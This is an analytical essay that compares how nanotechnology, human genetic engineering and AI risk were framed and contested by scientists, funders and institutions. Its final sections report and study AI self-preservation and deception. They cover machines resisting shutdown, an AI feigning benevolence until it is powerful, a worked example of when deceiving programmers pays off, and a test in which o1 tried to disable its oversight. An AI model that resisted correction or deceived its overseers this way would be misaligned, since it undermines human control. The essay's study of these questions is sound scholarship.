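Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), brought the word "nanotechnology" to the public in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. A Japanese professor had used it in 1974 for very precise engineering, but Drexler used it for something far more ambitious. He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He expected assemblers to make people rich, repair the cells of ageing bodies and open up space for settlement. But if the copying got out of control, they might consume everything alive and leave the Earth covered in "grey goo". Drexler thought somebody would inevitably build assemblers, so he wanted society to prepare. Also in 1986, he and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute to tell the public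 about both the promise and the danger.

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced how the meaning of "nanotechnology" changed in the United States between 1986 and 2005. They interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and futurists. They also read 52 issues of the Foresight Institute's newsletter, 262 items from the journal *Science*, the transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 news stories, noting who spoke for nanotechnology and what they meant by it. Their evidence for the first few years comes mainly from the futurists, and some interviewees were recalling events from twenty years earlier, so the account is more reliable from the 1990s onwards.

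Until the early 1990s, futurists supplied both the hopes and the fears about nanotechnology. Drexler lectured around the country, taught a ten-week course at Stanford and testified in 1992 at a congressional hearing chaired by Al Gore, where he presented molecular manufacturing as a cure for pollution. Newspapers mentioned nanotechnology mostly in reviews of science fiction, and the few scientists who had heard of it considered it science fiction too. But in 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory had offered money for "nanotechnology" defined purely by size, as making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Much ordinary physics and chemistry fits that definition without involving assemblers. The Foresight Institute complained about this "broader, British meaning".

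American scientists took up the word "nanotechnology" in the 1990s. The most prominent was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. He had read Drexler's book in 1991, and he spoke at two Foresight Institute conferences. Scientists also had a financial reason to like the word. The government's medical research agency was on course to double its budget in five years, while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a nanotechnology programme was one way to get politicians excited about the physical sciences again. The scientists who asked for the money left out Drexler's self-copying machines but kept his talk of revolution. One physicist recalled that some of them had hyped the field "way beyond Drexler". In January 2000 President Clinton announced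 the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme worth billions of dollars.

Once the scientists had their programme, the futurists' fears threatened it. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of nanomachines that escapes from a laboratory, had a first printing of nearly 1.6 million copies. Europeans had recently turned against genetically modified food, and nanotechnology researchers did not want the same reaction to their work. The Stanford biophysicist Steven Block told *Science*, "The research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe."

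The futurists briefly kept a role as experts on risk. Peterson and Ray Kurzweil, who later helped to start the Singularity Summit, testified in April 2003 at a hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society, and long-term dangers dominated the discussion. That December the Initiative held a large workshop on the same subject with no futurists present. Its report covered social inequality, education and the possible harm from nanomaterials. The Foresight Institute never received a federal grant under the Initiative. By 2005 it had adopted the mission of ensuring "the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology" and had stopped emphasising self-replication.

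Congress nearly ordered a study of whether Drexler's idea of molecular manufacturing was feasible. According to The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to him, a version of the nanotechnology bill that became law in late 2003 required the study, but late in the process somebody changed the wording to "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted to a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to get the study removed. This is a clear example of agenda-setting power, because the companies did not have to win the argument about assemblers if they could keep the government from studying them.

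### Drexler, Smalley and boundary work

Sociologists call this kind of expulsion boundary work. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) defines it as scientists attributing selected qualities to science to draw a social line between it and other activities. Gieryn studied how scientists draw this line in practice and what they gain from it, whereas philosophers had long looked for a quality that all science and only science has. Scientists gain authority and jobs, deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference.

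Scientists draw the boundary of science differently depending on whom they are arguing with. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science, described it as empirical and useful when he argued with clergymen, and as theoretical and pure when his rivals were engineers. Boundary work can still be justified, since astronomers are right to keep astrologers out of their departments. Whether it was justified against Drexler depends on the chemistry.

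*Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, introduced four letters in which Drexler and Smalley argued about whether assemblers were possible. Smalley had said they were impossible because they would need tiny fingers to place each atom. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in the right positions and let them react, much as enzymes do in living cells.

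Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could never make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. He asked Drexler to describe any enzyme-like chemistry he knew of that worked without water. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, only computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices, and referred Smalley to the calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). In his last letter, Smalley objected that simply pushing two molecules together usually causes an unwanted reaction. He wrote that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably this way.

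So far this was a dispute about chemistry, and Smalley's final demand was reasonable, because Drexler had calculations but no working device. Smalley then changed the subject, accusing Drexler of living in "a pretend world" and describing 30 essays he had read by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom believed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote, and he asked other chemists to join him in reassuring them. Frightening children doesn't make an idea false, but it gives a profession a good reason to disown the person who spread it. In his previous letter, Smalley had offered Drexler his "respect and thanks" and said that *Engines of Creation* had started his own journey in nanotechnology.

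The magazine also contributed to this. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that journalists at such publications turned many separate uncertainties about nanotechnology into a fight between two camps. A reader of the four letters could easily conclude that nanotechnology would lead either to Drexler's factories or to nothing more exciting than better materials. The British physicist Richard Jones held neither view. In *The future of nanotechnology*, published in Physics World, he distinguished the goal of machines that work with atomic precision, which he called "radical nanotechnology", from Drexler's plan for reaching it.

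Drexler eventually got something like the review he had asked for when the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reported on molecular manufacturing in 2006. In Drexler's summary, which an article in The New Atlantis called fair, the council found that his analysis rested on accepted science but that only experiments could show whether the idea would work. The same article said that no federal money had gone to those experiments by early 2010. The council's findings suggest that the label "lunatic fringe" was unfair, but they also make it hard to argue that excluding the futurists did much harm. Nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described, whereas the toxic particles that replaced grey goo in official reports do exist. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler later called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction",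 though he still thought that advanced nanotechnology raised serious dangers. Better knowledge alone would probably have led to some of the change in how people described the risk.

The scientists also failed to get rid of the futurists' ideas completely. They could decide who got grants and who came to workshops, but they had promoted their programme with a word that most people had learned from science fiction. Granqvist and Laurila conclude that anyone who borrows a popular idea in this way also takes on the meanings the public already gives it.

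### Was the vision hijacked?

Drexler's supporters tell a simpler story. They say the physicist Richard Feynman set out the vision in a 1959 lecture, Drexler named it, and the government voted money for it. They say chemists and materials scientists then hijacked the money, spent it on stain-resistant trousers and mocked Drexler.

Jones calls this account "misleading at almost every point" in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He says Feynman's lecture was a set of imaginative but loosely connected ideas, and people attached great significance to it afterwards. He thinks the story also gives Drexler too little credit, because Drexler's early work drew heavily on the molecular machinery of living cells, which Feynman had barely touched. But Jones thinks Drexler then took the wrong lesson from biology, since machines in water at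 that scale work on different principles from scaled-down gears and factories. He also finds the quarrel parochial. He estimates that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was happening in the United States, and says that researchers elsewhere carried on with their work.

Jones is persuasive about where the ideas came from, but he says little about why Congress funded the Initiative. Adam Keiper, who had told a version of the hijacking story in the *Wall Street Journal*, replied that he largely agreed with Jones except about the Initiative. The evidence on that point is mixed. *The New Atlantis* reported that a Texas congressman, during the debate on the 2003 law, spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication", so at least one politician seems to have had something like Drexler's machines in mind. But he spoke almost four years after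 Clinton's announcement, and the lobbyists of 1999 wanted a larger share of the budget for physics and chemistry.

"Hijacking" also implies that the money would otherwise have gone to Drexler, and there is no sign of that. The scientists used his word, and the excitement around it, to fund research they already wanted to do, and then told the public that he was a crank. The Foresight Institute's *Parricide*, a reply to another of Jones's posts, compares them to the man in the old joke who kills his parents and asks the court for mercy because he is an orphan. The complaint of ingratitude seems fair, even if Drexler was wrong about assemblers.

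### Thick and thin debate about human genes

The theologians who worried about genetic engineering lost in a less obvious way. The questions they had asked gradually disappeared from official discussion, although nobody called the theologians a lunatic fringe and some helped to found the new profession. The sociologist John Evans tried to explain why in *Playing God?* (2002), a history of the American debate about changing human genes.

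Evans distinguishes thick debates from thin ones in a passage that Ritola quotes in a review also called *Playing God?*. In a thick debate, people argue about ends and means together and ask whether an act is consistent with their ultimate values. For example, they might ask whether parents should be able to choose their children's traits. In a thin debate, they take the ends as given and ask which means would achieve them most effectively. Whether the patients in a gene-therapy trial have given informed consent is a thin question.

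To find out who had led the debate, Evans analysed which authors cited which others in writings on human genetic engineering from 1958 to 1995. He divided the writings into four periods with roughly equal numbers of publications. According to his project summary in the Louisville Institute's *Playing God?*, he also used interviews and documents from a government commission and a United Methodist Church commission that had written about the subject.

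In the 1950s scientists dominated the debate over human genetic engineering, and some of them had definite ideas about how to improve humanity. From the mid-1960s theologians challenged them about the purpose of this improvement. The theologians also alarmed the public, and legislators began to consider limits on some research. Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, summarizes Evans's account of how the scientists responded. They narrowed their stated goal to relieving suffering, which hardly anybody opposes. They also lobbied against regulation and steered the debate into government advisory commissions, which had little power and were more comfortable with questions about means than about purpose.

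Bioethicists filled many of the seats on these commissions. They worked from a short list of agreed goals: autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm. The process culminated in a presidential commission on medical ethics in the early 1980s, which considered how well various techniques served these goals and said little about what genetic science was for.

Evans thought that particular professions had made the debate thinner while competing for control of the subject, so it could have gone differently. He rejected the explanations that debate became thinner because democracy was expanding, and that modern societies inevitably replace argument about ends with calculation about means. In his earlier summary he put more weight on money and standing, for which bioethics had once relied on churches and other voluntary bodies but had come to depend on the state. He also found that religious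 arguments lost ground, and so did secular arguments that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences.

Wolpe, a bioethicist, admires the book but accuses Evans of arranging his categories to suit his conclusion. Evans counts as bioethicists only those who argue thinly. This excludes Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom nearly everyone in the field regards as its founders, and Leon Kass, whom President George W. Bush chose to chair his bioethics commission. If bioethicists are thin by definition, the conclusion that their rise made the debate thinner follows from the definition. Wolpe adds that the commissions' reports did discuss human dignity and the purposes of science, in language much like that of older codes on medical experiments.

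He also explains the shallowness of public debate differently. He suggests that in a liberal democracy, a government commission may have no business deciding what people should ultimately want, and that citizens should argue about that in newspapers, in church and at work. This reply accepts much of what Evans observed but denies that it was a loss. It holds only if these arguments eventually affect what the government does. Lammers (2002), in *Squelching moral debate*, doubts that they did. In his reading, legislators were afraid of the subject and passed it to the commissions, the commissions discussed means, and nobody with any power went back to the larger question. He says this excluded the public along with the theologians.

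Ritola's more philosophical objection is that Evans often writes as if thick debate meant judging acts right or wrong in themselves, when people who judge acts by their consequences can also argue about ultimate ends. Ritola also thinks Evans pays too little attention to whether the losing arguments were any good. An argument can fail because it is unclear, even if nobody pushed it aside. For example, "playing God" might cover every human interference with nature, including farming, or only miracles, and neither meaning helps a commission decide about gene therapy.

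Evans's data stop in 1995, and thick debate later returned to official bodies to some extent. Lammers noted that Bush's commission included people who raised exactly the kind of question Evans wanted raised. Evans also joined an official committee and, with its other members, wrote the National Academies' 2017 report on human genome editing, according to the publication list on his website, *The Ethics of Human Gene Editing*.

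### How bioethicists gained their authority

Robert Baker's history of American medical ethics makes the rise of the same profession look much more like a gain. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) quotes it at length. In Baker's account, from 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles and declined to make authoritative statements about them. This mattered little until medicine acquired heart transplants and machines that could keep unconscious people alive, and until the public learned of scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Courts and legislators wanted guidance that the association would not give, so they turned to a mix of former theologians, philosophers, lawyers, nurses and social scientists.

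Medical schools had neglected the subject just as badly. In a 1972 survey of 102 American schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required one in the first two years, and in 2008 all 59 schools in another survey did. Schools needed a textbook when they began to teach the subject, and the one available was *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A generation of doctors therefore learned to discuss ethics in terms of autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm, the same four ends that Evans complains about.

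Hospitals changed even faster. A survey of more than 400 large hospitals, published in 1983, found that 4.3 per cent had an ethics committee, and two years later the figure was 60 per cent. Differences between the surveys may explain part of the rise, but virtually all American hospitals now have a committee or an equivalent. Much of the credit goes to the same presidential commission in which Evans saw the final thinning of the debate on genes. The commission published a model law for setting up hospital ethics committees, and in 1988 the body that accredits hospitals began to require them.

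Evans and Baker can both be right. Evans studied official argument about a technology that hardly anyone was using on people yet, and whether to go ahead was still undecided. Baker writes mostly about hospitals, where doctors were already making decisions about dying patients without an agreed procedure. A short list of principles is a poor way to decide what the human species should become, but it is a great help to a committee that must decide within days whether to turn off a ventilator.

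Baker's comparison with Europe also suggests that thin debate may be better than the likely alternative. Doctors' organisations there kept control of medical ethics. The Dutch medical association negotiated rules for euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and Britain's National Health Service quietly kept older patients off kidney dialysis to save money. Bioethicists had little say in either case, and without them the British had no debate about dialysis at all.

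### What an AI funder took from these cases

Muehlhauser, who had earlier run MIRI, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy when the foundation was starting to spend heavily on AI safety. He chose his cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as the foundation saw it in mid-2016. The foundation's website also has a copy of Baum's feature on Drexler and Smalley, printed in June 2015, so somebody there may have been thinking about nanotechnology earlier.

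The report found that funders who wanted to build an academic field had usually tried the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses and research centres, and that these often worked. Funders got the most for their money in bioethics. Muehlhauser estimates that 10 to 20 million dollars from foundations and other early funders, spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s, played a major part in transforming medical ethics. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the Hastings Center, the first major institute in the field. The Kennedy Foundation paid for another at Georgetown University, and that institute's early staff wrote the standard textbook. Muehlhauser thinks the funders were lucky to get so much influence for the amount they spent.

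Muehlhauser took his warnings from molecular nanotechnology and from cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have just died in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Advocates of both went to the general public before they had done much technical work. They were also rude about the scientists they most needed to recruit, those in the closest fields, which were chemistry for nanotechnology and cryobiology for cryonics. The scientists resented the publicity and shut them out. According to a cryonicist's account, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, cryobiologists changed their professional society's rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels.

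Muehlhauser says he is very uncertain about this lesson, and that both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. Granqvist and Laurila's history gives another reason for caution. Smalley came to nanotechnology through Drexler's popular book and was still speaking at Foresight conferences in 1997. The scientists turned on the futurists in earnest after 2000, when they had a large programme to protect. Muehlhauser dates the programme to 2003, under Bush, which hides this order of events. Publicity made Drexler enemies, but it had also made his term, "nanotechnology", worth adopting. If he had spent the 1980s quietly publishing on chemistry, he might have avoided making enemies but also had no influence.

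People worried about AI did not act entirely as Muehlhauser's report later advised, and they did well anyway. Bostrom's bestseller and Musk's warnings came in 2014, two years before the experimental programme of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But the organisers of the 2015 Puerto Rico conference courted AI researchers instead of insulting them. Muehlhauser's advice probably confirmed a strategy that the field had already chosen.

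That strategy had a drawback that the report was not designed to measure. Muehlhauser was asking how research fields grow, and a field can grow without making anyone safer. A movement that avoids popular outreach so it won't annoy scientists will have more scientists on its side but fewer voters. Campos and Schiff found the AI movement in roughly this position. The report does describe causes that grew differently. Environmental and animal advocates relied mostly on many small donors, and they were able to campaign for things, such as wilderness, that no rich backer stood to profit from.

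### How far the cases apply to AI

In both fields, frightening talk threatened scientists' money or freedom. To protect themselves, chemists stopped promising nanobots and geneticists stopped promising to improve humanity. Officials then concentrated on harms they knew how to handle, such as toxic particles and a lack of patient consent. Many of these harms were serious and had previously received too little attention. But officials mostly stopped asking whether anyone should pursue the larger project, and for what purpose.

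The outcomes differed largely because American doctors, unlike chemists, had left important questions in their field for outsiders to answer. Hospitals and courts urgently needed guidance on real patients, and the doctors' association would not provide it, so outsiders could take over the job. Drexler could not make progress unless chemists agreed that assemblers were possible, and no official faced a deadline for deciding anything about them. AI has been closer to bioethics in this respect, because most computer scientists had ignored the question of what would happen if their field succeeded completely.

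Boundary work is also harder to use against Hinton and Bengio than it was against Drexler. Smalley could tell readers that Drexler did not understand real chemistry, but nobody can plausibly say that they do not understand neural networks. Scientists who think the fear of extinction is unscientific have to argue with some of the most respected people in their field, whereas Drexler had few allies of that standing. Assemblers were also never built, and Urbanomic's *Parallel Minds* suggests that this is partly why public attention moved on to AI, whose promised benefits and dangers looked more likely to become real.

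The biggest difference between AI and these earlier concerns is that many of the people worried about AI also build it. Drexler would have liked to do the same with nanotechnology. He told Smalley that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies "imperative", and that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament. The founders of several AI companies have reasoned in much the same way, but they had billions of dollars to act on the argument, while Drexler had a newsletter and some small grants.

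Evans's account therefore needs some changes to fit AI. The scientists he describes wanted to keep control of their research and needed commissions made up of other people to reassure the public about it. An AI company whose founders share the worry can employ its own safety researchers and ethicists. It doesn't have to push aside the thick question of whether to build the technology, because its founders may have thought about it for years and sincerely concluded that they should. A safety researcher who joins later can still disagree with the founders, but the job is to work out how to build the technology safely.

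## How did the description of the risk change on the way?

A researcher working out how to build powerful AI safely and an advocate who wants nobody to build it may both believe that AI might kill everyone, but they describe the risk differently. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford argued in 1988 that when a movement frames a problem, it has to explain what is wrong and who is to blame, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to act. Agreement on one of these doesn't guarantee agreement on the others, so the researcher may ask for a research grant while the advocate asks for a treaty.

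In 1986, Snow and Benford, with Burke Rochford and Steven Worden, described four ways in which movements bring their frames into line with what potential recruits believe. They called this frame alignment, a term unrelated to AI alignment. Bridging means reaching people who already agree but have no contact with the movement, for instance by writing to members of a sympathetic organisation. Amplification means emphasising something the audience already values, such as the safety of children. Extension means taking up causes outside the movement's original purpose because potential recruits care about them, as a peace group might take up local poverty. Transformation requires the biggest change from recruits, who must replace their old understanding of a subject with a new one, as religious converts do. Benford and Snow later noted that extension often causes disputes within a movement over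 purity and territory.

All four have occurred in AI safety. The 2023 statement on extinction amplified a widely shared fear, and MIRI transformed its own frame when it went from wanting to build superintelligence to wanting to stop it. In the 2010s, however, advocates most needed a bridge to machine-learning researchers, and to build it they had to change how they described the danger.

### Four versions of the off-switch problem

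The worry that a capable AI system might resist being switched off appears in documents from every stage of this history. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument for it well known in 2008, and in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he reduced it to the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, it has a reason to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. The argument doesn't require the robot to feel fear or to hate anyone.

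The early advocates thought AI could cause human extinction. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because it could not pursue its goals if people destroyed it first. Their remedy was "Friendly AI", a machine that would keep its good intentions as it rewrote its own code, and they wanted theoretical computer scientists to start working on it.

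Neither text called for a halt. Yudkowsky and colleagues mentioned Bill Joy's proposal to restrict dangerous technologies worldwide, but they thought a treaty would be hard to enforce and that a well-designed AI would bring enormous benefits. Bostrom went further and concluded that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He expected somebody to build it eventually, and he thought it could protect humanity from other dangers, particularly weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both technologies.

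Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) turned the worry into a mathematical problem in *Corrigibility*, a joint paper by MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. They tried to design a machine that would accept correction. They defined a corrigible machine as one that at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It also doesn't deceive them, it repairs broken safety measures or reports the fault, and any new machine it builds is corrigible too.

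An obvious design is to give the machine its normal goal until somebody presses the shutdown button, and then reward it for shutting down. It is hard to decide how large that reward should be. Suppose the normal task is worth 10 points and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. The machine can deceive them, which lowers the value of the task to 9 points but cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent. If the reward for shutting down is *r* points, the machine averages 5 + 0.5*r* points by being honest and 8.1 + 0.1*r* by deceiving them. Deception therefore scores higher whenever *r* is below 7.75.

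Too large a reward is also dangerous. If the machine can give up 1 point to raise the chance of a shutdown to 90 per cent, it will do so whenever *r* is above 10.25, perhaps by alarming the programmers into pressing the button. A reward of exactly 10 removes the incentive both to prevent a shutdown and to cause one, because the machine scores the same either way. But a machine that is indifferent to its button has no particular reason to keep the button working, or to put one in the machines it builds. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. They wrote that failure to make a system corrigible seemed "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology".

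*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) next described the risk as one of accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may come from poor design. Its main example was an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room, or switch off its own vision so that it can't find any mess. It might experiment with pushing a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The paper also asked how people could supervise a robot whose work they had no time to check, and how the robot would cope in a building unlike the one it had trained in.

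Amodei and colleagues knew the older arguments and chose not to rely on them. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully, and that doing so could lead to vague speculation. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. They mentioned the off switch once, in a parenthesis in their discussion of limiting side effects, and called it an interesting problem in its own right. They thought larger accidents deserved attention, though the risk was hard to measure. They did not discuss whether anyone should build such systems.

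By 2025 the concern about the off switch had reappeared in company policy. Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, policies that tie safeguards to how dangerous their models become. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, covers the possibility of misaligned models interfering with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The company tests for the abilities a model would need to do this. Its proposed safeguards include automatic monitoring of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and a review of the safety argument before release.

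The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest governments have come to a shared description of the danger. Yoshua Bengio led the large group of experts who wrote its first edition, published in January 2025 with the backing of some thirty countries. It covers "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. According to the report, some experts thought this implausible, others thought it likely, and some took seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction. The group's job was to summarise evidence for policymakers, so it recommended no policies.

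| Text | Harm | Remedy | Who acts | Is not building it an option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Human extinction | A machine with stable, benevolent aims | Mainly theoretical computer scientists | They considered worldwide restriction and set it aside |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accidents, from a broken vase upwards | Better methods of design and training, found by experiment | Machine-learning researchers | Does not come up |
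| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | A model undermines its operators' control | Tests, monitoring and review before release | The company | The company can hold back a particular model |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Loss of control, with extinction as a disputed possibility | Better evidence and technical safeguards | Policymakers | No recommendation either way |

The harm gets milder in the 2016 row, but a later document backed by governments mentions extinction again, so institutions did not simply soften the concern. The early advocates had already rejected the option of not building, so that was not lost along the way either. MIRI's demand for a halt came after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so machine-learning researchers can hardly have removed it from the original framing. The closest thing to it in the early texts is the 2015 remark about giving up on a project.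 A company that won't release a model until it has adequate safeguards applies a weaker form of the same rule, and the company itself decides what is adequate.

The proposed remedy changed more than the description of the harm did. Soares and colleagues wanted a machine with no incentive to resist, and they warned against building one with that incentive and then trying to stop it. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of trouble is closer to the approach they warned against. The companies' best defence is that nobody has found a way to build a machine without the incentive, so for now they need some way to notice trouble.

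### Who owns the word "safety"?

The four texts are only examples, and the wider technical literature is mixed. Although the field began with concern about existential risk from AI, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed that risk at length. They were referring only to technical agendas, and they acknowledged a large informal literature on the subject. They also listed MIRI's agenda on aligning superintelligence among related work, so they must have meant that such agendas took the danger as a starting point without examining how it might come about.

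Critch and Krueger suggested several reasons for the silence. Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their inventions might do. Extinction involves so many people's interests that a single researcher can hardly take it on, and its association with science fiction put some academics off. Most work that might help prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, which are easier to explain. They saw this overlap as an advantage because it let people with different worries work together. Still, they used a separate term, "existential safety", for their own concern, which suggests that "AI safety" no longer conveyed it.

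Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, measured what the published research covers. In November 2023 they searched two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning in "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential papers, then screened them all for relevance and kept 383. The largest of their eight categories dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels or corrupted images that cause a model to make mistakes. The smallest was "undesirable behavior", and their leading example was a paper on corrigibility.

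The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research covers much more than the risk of extinction, but weaker evidence that worry about extinction faded. Statisticians and engineers used the word "robust" long before anyone spoke of AI safety, so a search for it will find many papers by people who never had that worry. The review also left out online forums and most preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review), where much of the work on extinction appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these limits. They see AI safety as continuing a long tradition of making aircraft, medicines and software safe, and think that people who equate it with preventing extinction have narrowed it. On this view, the advocates are newcomers whose framing drives away researchers who want safe AI but don't expect a catastrophe.

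In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which definition of the field would be most useful. They propose that research belongs to it if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Most safety researchers would probably agree if asked, but many treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this also matters outside universities, because a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and whom politicians consult. They want researchers who study social harms to take part in the same political conversations as those who study catastrophes.

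That would be fairer to the first group and would probably prevent some harm. But it would make the field's size an even poorer guide to how many people work on extinction risk.

Politicians have used "safety" in both ways. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares a 2022 White House blueprint, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with a California bill about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term from the sociology of science for something that lets groups cooperate while they understand it differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for instance, put civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons under one heading. This is frame extension on a large scale, and it led to the disputes Benford and Snow would expect. At the Bletchley summit, Vice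 President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not "existential" for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with a faked explicit photograph.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they use the terms of safety engineering without their established meaning. Engineers use a "safety case" to show, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The standard for what is acceptable is set first, ideally through public deliberation, and can be expressed as a number. In the strictest category the paper describes, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

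They found nothing comparable in the companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind wrote of setting a target based on a safety case, but a safety case is meant to show that a system meets a target already set. Under another framework definition, a company would argue that its models won't try to cause "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying what that means or how small the chance should be. The meaning of "red-teaming" changed in a similar way. In computer security it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, while AI companies use it to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

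Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and they write mainly about military uses. The companies could answer that the old methods don't fit a general-purpose model, which has no single use and no known failure rate, but an engineer would take that as a reason to keep the model out of weapons and power stations. The criticism also complicates any account in which companies took the word "safety" from people worried about extinction, because engineers can say that those people took it from engineering.

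### Pressure, evidence or newcomers?

Perhaps institutions pushed people to describe the risk in milder terms. The original version certainly met hostility. Omohundro recalled members of his early audiences standing up, red in the face, and screaming. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, reported that researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Olah (2016), announcing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, contrasted it with earlier discussion, which he called "very hypothetical and speculative". People who wanted a hearing in 2016 therefore had good reason to use milder examples, such as a robot knocking over a vase.

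That paper's acknowledgements suggest that pressure is only part of the explanation. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, supported Paul Christiano's work on it. Amodei and colleagues also thanked Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation was just beginning to prioritize AI risk, and Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, for helpful discussions. So people from the movement helped change how the risk was described and funded some of that work. Amodei and Christiano also expected gradual progress, which gave them reason to prefer experiments on existing systems, whatever the audience thought of superintelligence.

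Evidence from large language models can't explain the change of 2016, because the first influential ones were still a few years away. It better explains what happened later. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 specialists for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024, and nine of them thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments. Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, defended the older work, saying that theory was the best anyone could do without capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Now that better models were available, he thought the best research was all empirical.

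Some interviewees thought that language models had undermined the old arguments as well as the old methods. Alex Turner pointed out that these models don't behave like literal-minded genies. A user can ask for a small computer program in a few words and usually get what they had in mind. Jamie Bernardi said that people had imagined an agent reasoning its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas current systems get most of their ability from huge amounts of training data. He suggested that if such a system seeks power, it may have learned to do so from people.

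In late 2024, testers told OpenAI's o1 model to pursue a goal at all costs and let it discover that its operators planned to shut it down. It tried to disable its oversight mechanism in about 5 per cent of cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* treats this behaviour as something that theorists had predicted for years. They had, but the result doesn't show that their reasoning was right. A model might resist because it has worked out that it can't reach its goal while it is off, or because it was trained on many stories in which machines resist. The instruction to succeed at all costs also makes the result less surprising. Still, the test shows that a system can understand what people want and interfere with their control anyway, so Turner's observation about genies is less reassuring than it seems.

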